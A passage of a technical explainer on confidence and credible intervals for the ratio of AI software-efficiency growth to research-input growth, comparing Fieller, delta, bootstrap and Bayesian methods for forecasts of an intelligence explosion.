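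The evidence for the minimum has to be separate from the data behind the estimate of 1.15. Erdil and colleagues warn against priors based on intuitions that come from knowing the data, because the analyst then makes a "double update" on the same evidence. This makes the interval too narrow.

### Credible intervals and coverage

If the prior and the model are right, a 95% credible interval contains r with 95% probability. Someone with one data set wants to know this probability, and Neyman's theory of confidence intervals does not provide it. But unlike a confidence interval, a credible interval is guaranteed 95% coverage only on average over the prior. If someone repeatedly drew true growth rates from the prior, simulated data from them and computed the interval, 95% of the intervals would contain the true r, but coverage at particular values of r can be much lower.

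Suppose software grows at 1.00 a year and research input at 0.01, so r is 100. With case B's errors and a prior that is flat above zero, the credible interval would contain r in only about a sixth of samples. This barely affects coverage averaged over the prior, because the prior gives little weight to input growth that slow. No other prior would fix the problem completely, because a posterior's percentiles are always finite and Dufour's theorem rules out guaranteed coverage for intervals with finite endpoints.

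In case A, the distinction matters little in practice. The flat prior gives almost exactly Fieller's limits, so 0.34 to 1.99 is both a credible interval and a confidence interval with close to 95% coverage.

### Half-Cauchy priors on the two exponents

Researchers who fit the Jones law instead of dividing growth rates need priors for λ and β. Erdil and colleagues chose an independent half-Cauchy prior with unit scale for each exponent because it restricts the exponents very little beyond making them positive. Its density is 2/(π(1 + x²)) for x > 0, and a share p of its probability lies below tan(πp/2), so the median is 1 and the middle 90% runs from 0.079 to 12.7.

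These two priors imply a prior for r = λ/β. For a given β, r takes a particular value when λ = rβ, so the density of r comes from multiplying the two densities and averaging over β:

f(r) = ∫ β × [2/(π(1 + r²β²))] × [2/(π(1 + β²))] dβ = (4/π²) ln r/(r² − 1)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The median is 1, because exchanging λ and β turns r into 1/r but leaves the prior unchanged. For large t, the probability that r exceeds t is approximately (4/π²)(ln t + 1)/t, which falls to 5% at t = 37.5. By symmetry, another 5% lies below 1/37.5 = 0.027. The 90% range is therefore 0.027 to 37.5, about three orders of magnitude.

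This prior does not favour either side of the explosion threshold. It also allows denominators close to zero, where the half-Cauchy density is highest, so the prior for r has no finite mean.

### Posteriors from a single data point

Erdil and colleagues applied these priors to four fields for which they had only an average rate of software progress. Computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error) are branches of AI. The other two are SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. They measured research input as the number of authors publishing on each subject each year, using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. They then fitted a version of the Jones law with random fluctuations.

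| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% credible interval | Plain ratio g_A/g_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. The posterior probability that r exceeds 1 is between 75% and 95% for computer vision and between 50% and 75% for linear programming.

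The intervals are far narrower than the prior, even though they rest on a single observation. r cannot be identified from one total efficiency gain alone, because for any λ and β, some value of the constant θ reproduces the gain exactly. The narrowing therefore depends on the prior for θ. Erdil and colleagues scaled that prior so that software initially grows at around r × g_I, which makes balanced growth the typical outcome. Observed growth of g_A then implies an r near g_A/g_I. The close match between the posterior median and the plain ratio in computer vision is therefore mostly a result of this choice, and does not independently confirm the ratio. They acknowledge that the scaling matters a good deal. When progress is much slower than the scaling predicts, the estimate tends to shift toward stronger diminishing returns, which lowers r.

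They argue that the Bayesian method is still better than plain division, which relies on the same model and gives no interval. This is a fair argument for the intervals, but a weaker reason to prefer the median of 1.08 to the ratio of 1.51 in linear programming, where the difference may reflect the prior as much as the data.

### What the posteriors leave out

The model treats each doubling time as exact. For computer vision, the study behind the 9-month estimate gave a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, according to Tadepalli. This implies software growth of between 0.33 and 2.08 a year. If that error is independent of the others and r moves in proportion to g_A, including it would widen the 90% interval from 0.82–2.42 to roughly 0.5–3.4.

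The figure for SAT solvers is even weaker. Erdil and colleagues took it from a paper that found algorithms had contributed at least as much progress as hardware. They combined this finding with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, and so treated a lower bound as an exact growth rate. The only interval in the table that excludes 1 is based on the least precise measurement.

The posteriors also assume that author counts measure research input correctly. Forethought uses the computer-vision result as evidence that r is above 1, but notes that the true uncertainty is wider. For example, the average quality of researchers may have changed, or another way of counting them may be more appropriate.

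The separate exponents are much less certain than their ratio. In computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02 and the one for β from 0.22 to 4.05, so each spans a factor of about 20, while the interval for r spans a factor of three. These widths imply a correlation of about 0.93 between log λ and log β. Drawing λ and β independently from their published intervals would give a 90% interval for r of roughly 0.2 to 12. Simulations should therefore draw λ and β jointly, or draw r directly.

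### Language models, with papers as the input

Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models. They measured research input by the number of papers that OpenAlex classifies under both natural language processing and deep learning. The median r was 1.89, with a 90% credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, the median was 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09.

The interval for language models is entirely above 1, so it excludes Ho and Whitfill's laboratory-based estimate of 0.96. The two estimates use much the same rate of software progress, but the first measures research input by counting papers and the second by OpenAI's staff and compute. If the posterior median is close to the plain ratio, papers grew at about 0.58 a year, half the 1.15 for OpenAI's inputs. A credible interval computed from one input series does not include the uncertainty about which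 series to use. Ho and Whitfill point out that counts of language papers omit ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses residual connections, which owe much to computer vision.

The model again takes software growth as known. In the 2024 study behind the 3× rate, the original 95% interval extends down to about 1.8× a year (0.58 in logs), and at that rate the ratio would be about 1.0. Combining this error in software growth with the posterior on a log scale lowers the 5th percentile from 1.07 to about 0.9, and the probability that r exceeds 1 from about 97% to about 91%. The result still favours an r above 1, but less strongly than the published interval does.

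### A range chosen by judgement

Davidson and Houlden needed r for a forecast, so they wanted its value at the time when AI fully automates AI research. They start from the 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it in five steps:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training efficiency also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
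| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They then draw r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which are a third of 1.2 and three times 1.2. This makes r as likely to be below 1.2 as above it. The probability that r exceeds 1 is ln 3.6/ln 9 = 58%, which they round to 60%.

The distribution also gives no probability to values outside the bounds. If the true r were 4, the range would exclude it, even though the estimate was 4 before the last three adjustments. The factor of three is a judgement rather than a calculation from the errors in the steps, but its size is reasonable. Independent errors of 25% in each of the five adjustments, combined with the uncertainty in the vision estimate, would give about the same spread. Errors of 50% would give a much wider one.

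This r should not be pooled with the plain ratios because it counts improvements in capability as well as efficiency, and it already includes a reduction for fixed experimental compute.

Davidson and Houlden argue for drawing r directly rather than calculating it from draws of the exponents. They accept that the exponents are more fundamental, but say that the best evidence is about the ratio. If the data suggest that r is 2, a high draw for λ should come with a high β, and drawing r first ensures this. The correlation of 0.93 in the computer-vision posterior supports their argument.

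### Simulating two conditions together

Tadepalli's October 2026 simulation is the most thorough of this kind. In his model, an explosion requires two ratios to exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is g_A/g_I, where A is how cheaply AI can do research tasks it has already mastered. The capability ratio measures how quickly the share of research tasks that only humans can do is shrinking, relative to what an explosion would require:

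capability ratio = k s g_h/((1 − σ) g_I)

Here g_h is the growth rate of the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled human, and s is the share of that growth due to software. The index k measures how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. The elasticity σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution |
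|---|---|---|---|
| Software growth, g_A | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Lognormal |
| Research input growth, g_I | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform |
| Task-length growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Lognormal |
| Software share, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
| Substitution elasticity, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

Tadepalli drew all six inputs independently 200,000 times. The efficiency ratio has a median of 1.07 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and exceeds 1 in 56% of draws. The delta method on the log scale gives almost the same interval, 0.46 to 2.5. The logarithm of g_A has a standard deviation of 0.40 and that of g_I about 0.17, which combine to 0.43, and the limits come from dividing and multiplying 1.07 by e^(1.96 × 0.43). The simulated interval has a finite upper limit because the distribution for g_I excludes values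 below 0.64.

The simulation is more useful for the capability ratio and for the two conditions together. The capability ratio exceeds 1 in 85% of draws, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Its median is 2.01, compared with 3.45 when the inputs are set to their central values, because some of the input ranges are not centred on those values. For instance, the range for σ has a midpoint of 0.42, while the central value is 0.61. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of draws. This is slightly more than the 48% expected if they were independent, because they have the same denominator and slow input growth raises them together.

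Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence. The same caution applies to the 56%. His distribution for software growth leaves out most of the disagreement among its four sources. Raising the error from 0.37 to the 0.55 calculated earlier would include that disagreement and widen the interval for the efficiency ratio to about 0.32–3.6, but the share of draws above 1 would fall only from 56% to 54%. When the median is close to 1, this share stays near one half whatever the quality of the data, so it is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

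He also calculated how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. On average, learning g_A exactly would remove 45% of the variance in that yes-or-no outcome. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%, of which g_I alone accounts for 11 percentage points. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between g_A and the other inputs. Both conditions hold in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of software growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Software growth contributes about 85% of the variance in the log of the efficiency ratio.

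### Why to report medians and percentiles

With a flat prior and normal errors, the simulated ratios have no finite mean, for the same reason that the estimated ratio has none. Even a finite mean can mislead, because averaging r and averaging 1/r can put r on opposite sides of the threshold. Tadepalli's efficiency ratio is close to lognormal, so its mean is about 1.18, well above the median of 1.07. But the mean of 1/r in the same draws is about 1.03, which corresponds to an r of 0.97. The median of 1/r is 1/1.07, so the median gives the same r either way, and the other percentiles convert in the same way.

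The percentiles of r have to come from the ratios computed in each simulated draw. For linear programming, dividing the posterior median of λ (1.26) by that of β (1.29) gives 0.98, whereas the median of the simulated ratios is 1.08.

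## Choosing an interval and reporting it

All the methods give nearly the same interval when research input growth is precisely estimated and very different intervals when it is not, so the choice among them depends mainly on the denominator z-score. Statisticians have compared the methods' coverage in simulations from medicine and economics, which involve the same problem of dividing by an uncertain number.

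### Coverage in simulations

Polsky, Glick and colleagues (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Cost–Effectiveness Ratios*, simulated clinical trires in which mortality was ten percentage points lower in one group than in the other. They varied the death rates, the distribution of costs (normal or lognormal) and the correlation between costs and effects (from −0.5 to 0.5). They compared the delta interval, Fieller's interval, a bootstrap interval and a "box" interval (another name for the rectangle method). Fieller's interval and the bootstrap had the most accurate coverage. The delta interval tended to put the upper limit too low, as it does in case A.

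*The Direct Integral Method for Confidence Intervals for the Ratio of Two Location Parameters* (Wang, Wang and Carroll, 2015) tested seven methods on a ratio of two regression slopes, where the true ratio was 1. Wang, Wang and Carroll generated 2,000 data sets for each combination of slope and sample size. Their own method calculates the percentiles of the estimated ratio by numerical integration, which gives the same limits as a parametric percentile bootstrap with unlimited draws. The table shows the coverage of three of the 95% intervals they tested, in order of the denominator's z-score. The first of these intervals is equivalent to the delta method.

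| Denominator z-score | Observations per group | Delta | Fieller | Percentiles | Fieller sets that were unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 18 | 88.6% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 18.2% |
| 3.6 | 25 | 91.4% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| 3.8 | 18 | 89.4% | 95.1% | 95.9% | 5.7% |
| 4.8 | 25 | 92.2% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 1.0% |
| 5.3 | 50 | 93.0% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 0.2% |
| 7.1 | 50 | 93.1% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 0.0% |

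With 2,000 data sets, each figure is accurate to about one percentage point. In every row, coverage is at least 95% for Fieller's interval and the percentile interval, but below 95% for the delta interval.

The delta interval does better in case A, where it covers r in about 95.5% of samples despite a z-score of only 4.6. In the simulations, the two slopes are about equally imprecise, so the denominator contributes half the variance of the ratio. In case A, the denominator contributes less than a third, which is just within the range where the delta interval is reliable according to Angrist and Kolesár's result. The simulated delta intervals also use multipliers from the normal distribution, which are slightly too small for 18 observations.

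The 2021 paper that proposed a penalized version of Fieller's interval reports simulation results by power, the probability that the data show the denominator to be different from zero. A power of 80% corresponds to a true z-score of about 2.8 for the denominator. With 20 pairs of normal observations, the delta interval's coverage was 93.6% at 99% power, 92.1% at 80% and 84.1% at 20%. The coverage of Fieller's interval stayed within half a percentage point of 95% throughout.

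The penalized interval moves the estimated denominator away from zero, so its limits are always finite. Its coverage stayed above 95% down to 60% power, but at 20% power it was 83.7%, no better than the delta interval's. The impossibility theorems predict this failure for any method that always gives a bounded interval. An analyst who calculates a z-score of 1.9 cannot tell whether the true value is 1 or 3, so cannot know whether the penalized interval has adequate coverage.

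### Why the studies disagree

*Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) recommends the delta interval with a bias correction because it is simple. The paper simulated 10,000 data sets at each of four sample sizes and found that every method it tested had about 95% coverage with 200 or more observations. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found that the delta interval's coverage can fall below the nominal level even in fairly large samples if the denominator's mean is close to zero.

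These findings are compatible, because a large sample helps only if it makes the denominator precise. A thousand observations whose mean is a twentieth of their standard deviation give a z-score of only 1.6, while 25 observations whose mean is five times their standard deviation give a z-score of 25. *Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters* uses the second example as its normal-data design, and all the methods work well there.

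The studies also disagree about the bootstrap. In the 2015 simulations by Wang and colleagues, at a z-score of 2.9, the parametric bootstrap interval had a median length of 4.2 and an average length of 1,948, while Fieller's had a median length of 3.0. The 2021 study ranked the bootstrap last. But in both the 2015 results and the 2021 study's worked examples, the lengths of the 90%, 95% and 99% bootstrap intervals are in the proportions 1.64, 1.96 and 2.58. The intervals must therefore be multiples of the bootstrap standard error, which is meaningless for a ratio with a weak denominator.

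These results are therefore not evidence against percentile limits, which performed well in the 2015 simulations when calculated by integration. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* also found that the percentile bootstrap reached its stated coverage at smaller sample sizes than the delta method.

Skewed data cause a third disagreement. *Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters* recommends an interval that corrects for both skewness and bias. With 25 pairs of strongly correlated lognormal observations, that interval covered the true ratio 87% of the time, compared with 81% for both the delta-method and Fieller intervals. Skewness can plausibly reduce coverage this much in a small sample.

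The paper's results for large samples are harder to believe. It reports only 86% coverage for the delta and Fieller intervals with 1,000 such pairs, whereas standard theory predicts a shortfall of well under one percentage point. Its average interval widths for normal data hardly change between 25 and 1,000 observations, although they should shrink by a factor of about six. The simulation may contain an error, so it is weak evidence against Fieller's method.

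Normal approximations can also fail when the data are counts of rare events. Beyene and Moineddin simulated disease rates in areas with 50 to 80 people and found that both the delta and Fieller intervals could have negative lower limits, even though a ratio of rates cannot be negative. For such data, they prefer an interval based on the likelihood of the counts.

All these studies simulate independent observations from a known distribution. An analyst of AI software usually has a few years of correlated data, or only a published range, so all of these methods probably have lower coverage in practice than in the simulations.

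### A procedure based on the denominator z-score

The first step is to divide the estimate of g_I by its standard error.

| Denominator z-score | What to report | Origin of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 9 | Any of the standard intervals | Finney's rule from biological assay |
| About 3 to 9 | Fieller's interval, or percentiles of simulated ratios | Franz's rule for the bootstrap |
| Below about 3 | The Fieller set, whatever its shape, and the test of r = 1 | Franz's rule; below 1.96 the 95% set is unbounded |

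The upper cut-off comes from biological assay, where researchers measure a drug's potency by dividing two regression estimates. The statistician David Finney summarised the denominator's imprecision as g = (1.96 s_I/g_I)². The delta and Fieller intervals are similar when g is below about 0.05, which requires a z-score above 1.96/√0.05 ≈ 8.8. Cochran's rule for ignoring the bias of a ratio gives a similar cut-off of 10.

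If the running example had a z-score of 8.8, with s_A still 0.35, the delta interval would be 0.32 to 1.59 and Fieller's would be 0.35 to 1.66. Even if all the uncertainty came from the denominator, the delta interval would miss the true ratio in only 5.1% of samples, although nearly all the misses would still be on the same side. It would miss in 6.6% of samples at a z-score of 5 and in 8.8% at a z-score of 3.

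In the middle range, Fieller's interval needs only the growth rates, their standard errors and their covariance. Percentiles are more useful when the errors are not normal or when r is part of a larger calculation. Case A, the Stockfish fit (z-score 7.2) and Tadepalli's input growth (about 5.7) are all in this range.

The choice between the delta and Fieller methods matters more when the covariance is negative. In case A, both methods give a lower limit of 0.43 at a correlation of 0.5, but at −0.5 the delta limit is 0.08 and the Fieller limit is 0.29. Using the same compute data for both growth rates tends to make the covariance negative, so an analyst who does this has more reason to avoid the delta method.

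The lower cut-off is Franz's condition for a safe bootstrap interval. About 0.1% of simulated denominators are negative when the denominator's z-score is 3, compared with about 2.3% when it is 2, which is close to the 2.5% in the lower tail of a 95% percentile interval.

When the denominator's z-score is between 2 and 3, Fieller's interval is finite but may be very long. Lye and Hirschberg give the example of a 2002 smoking ban in gambling venues in Victoria, Australia. They estimated how many more gaming machines venues near the state border would need to make up for customers lost to New South Wales, which had no ban. Their estimate is 8.8%, the ratio of two regression coefficients (4.45/0.503), and the denominator's z-score is 2.7. If the errors are uncorrelated, the delta interval is −1.0% to 18.7% and Fieller's is 1.4% to 39%. Fieller's upper limit is about twice as high, and only Fieller's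 interval excludes zero.

In this range, which includes the fit to American productivity, it is best to give the Fieller set at two or more confidence levels.

These cut-offs assume that the standard errors are known precisely. With five years of data, Fieller's set is finite only if the z-score is above 3.18, the critical value from Student's t, and Finney's rule requires a z-score above 14. Case A's z-score of 4.6 would then be much closer to the first threshold than to the second.

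The z-score is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 1, so a calculated value of 4.6 is compatible with a true value from about 2.6 to 6.6. Choosing a method according to the calculated value could therefore bring back the loss of coverage that Tsao found when analysts switch methods. The safest policy is to calculate Fieller's set every time and use the z-score to choose what else to report. The test of whether r exceeds 1 should use the difference between the growth rates, whatever the z-score.

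### Cases A and B under every method

The table brings together the 95% intervals for the running example, which has an estimated ratio of 0.96 in both cases.

| Method | Case A (z-score 4.6) | Case B (z-score 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator treated as exact | 0.36 to 1.55 | 0.36 to 1.55 |
| Delta, on r | 0.23 to 1.68 | −0.19 to 2.10 |
| Delta, with bias correction | 0.17 to 1.66 | −0.69 to 2.09 |
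| Delta, on ln r | 0.45 to 2.04 | 0.29 to 3.17 |
| Box | 0.25 to 2.71 | above 0.18 or below −16 |
| Fieller | 0.34 to 1.99 | above 0.29 or below −42 |
| Bootstrap, percentile | 0.34 to 1.99 | −1.8 to 6.3 |
| Bootstrap, bias-corrected | 0.34 to 1.99 | 0.17 to 8.2 |
| Bootstrap, basic | −0.08 to 1.57 | −4.4 to 3.7 |
| Bootstrap, studentized | 0.45 to 1.80 | 0.57 to 2.9 |
| Bayesian, g_I above 0 | 0.34 to 1.99 | 0.29 to 6.5 |
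| Bayesian, g_I above 0.41 | 0.34 to 1.98 | 0.28 to 2.6 |
| One-sided p-value for r > 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Fieller's method, two of the bootstraps and both Bayesian calculations give almost the same limits in case A. An analyst can report 0.34 to 1.99 without worrying much about the choice of method, because the uncertainty about s_A matters more.

In case B, the finite upper limits range from 1.55 to 8.2, and none of them comes from the data alone. The Bayesian interval, 0.28 to 2.6, is the most useful finite one if there is separate evidence that research input grew by at least 50% a year.

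The last row hardly changes between the two cases, and a more sophisticated interval would not make either more informative about the threshold.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the interval from the published numbers. That requires:

- **Both growth rates and their errors**, on the log scale. If a published range is lopsided, the report should give the standard error implied by each half.
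- **The covariance**, or a statement that it is unknown, with the interval at correlations of −0.5 and 0.5.
- **The years and activities that each rate covers**, with any mismatch between them.
- **The quantity estimated**, which may be g_A/g_I or a ratio of fitted exponents, and any adjustment for experimental compute.
- **The method and its settings.** These include the confidence level, the critical value and, for a simulation, the distributions, the number of draws and any minimum imposed on g_I.
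- **The shape of the set.** An unbounded set should appear as it is, without an arbitrary upper limit.
- **The test of r = 1**, from the difference in growth rates.

For case A, a short version could read: "We estimate r at 0.96, with a 95% Fieller interval of 0.34 to 1.99. Software grew at 1.10 a year (standard error 0.35) and research input at 1.15 (standard error 0.25). We assume the errors are uncorrelated. A one-sided test of r ≤ 1 against r > 1 gives a p-value of 0.55."

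For case B, the second half of the first sentence would change to: "the 95% Fieller set contains all values above 0.29 and all values below −42. Since research input grew, r is at least 0.29, but the data give no upper limit."

In either case, a description of the data would follow, because none of these numbers shows whether growth was balanced or whether one company's inputs represent the whole field.

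### Signs of a bad interval

*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* points out that practitioners get no warning when a delta-method interval has poor coverage. Such an interval can look precise and plausible, so readers have to check how the analyst produced it.

The mean of the simulated ratios can be misleading because a few extreme draws can shift it substantially. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues (2015), the true ratio was 1 and the denominator's z-score was 2.9. The median of the 2,000 estimates was 1.00, but their mean was 2.85. The largest estimate had a magnitude of 3,138, which alone shifted the mean by 1.57. A mean well above the median suggests that a few draws with tiny denominators are inflating it.

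A confidence interval that is symmetric around the estimate usually comes from the delta method or a bootstrap standard error. If the z-score of the denominator, g_I, is below about 5, the upper limit of such an interval is probably too low. Readers cannot calculate this z-score if the report gives no standard error for g_I.

Discarding draws with negative input growth makes the interval look more sensible, as in case B, but does not make its upper limit more trustworthy. Discarding them amounts to using a prior that rules out negative growth, which is defensible if the analyst states it. Readers can look for the number of draws discarded and the z-score of the denominator.

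**The analyst treats g_I as exact.** Medical researchers sometimes call this the zero-variance method, and *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* compares it with the delta, Fieller and bootstrap intervals. A reader can detect this by dividing the limits for r by the estimate of r, and the limits for g_A by the estimate of g_A. In the running example both give 0.38 and 1.62, so the interval for r leaves out the uncertainty in research input.
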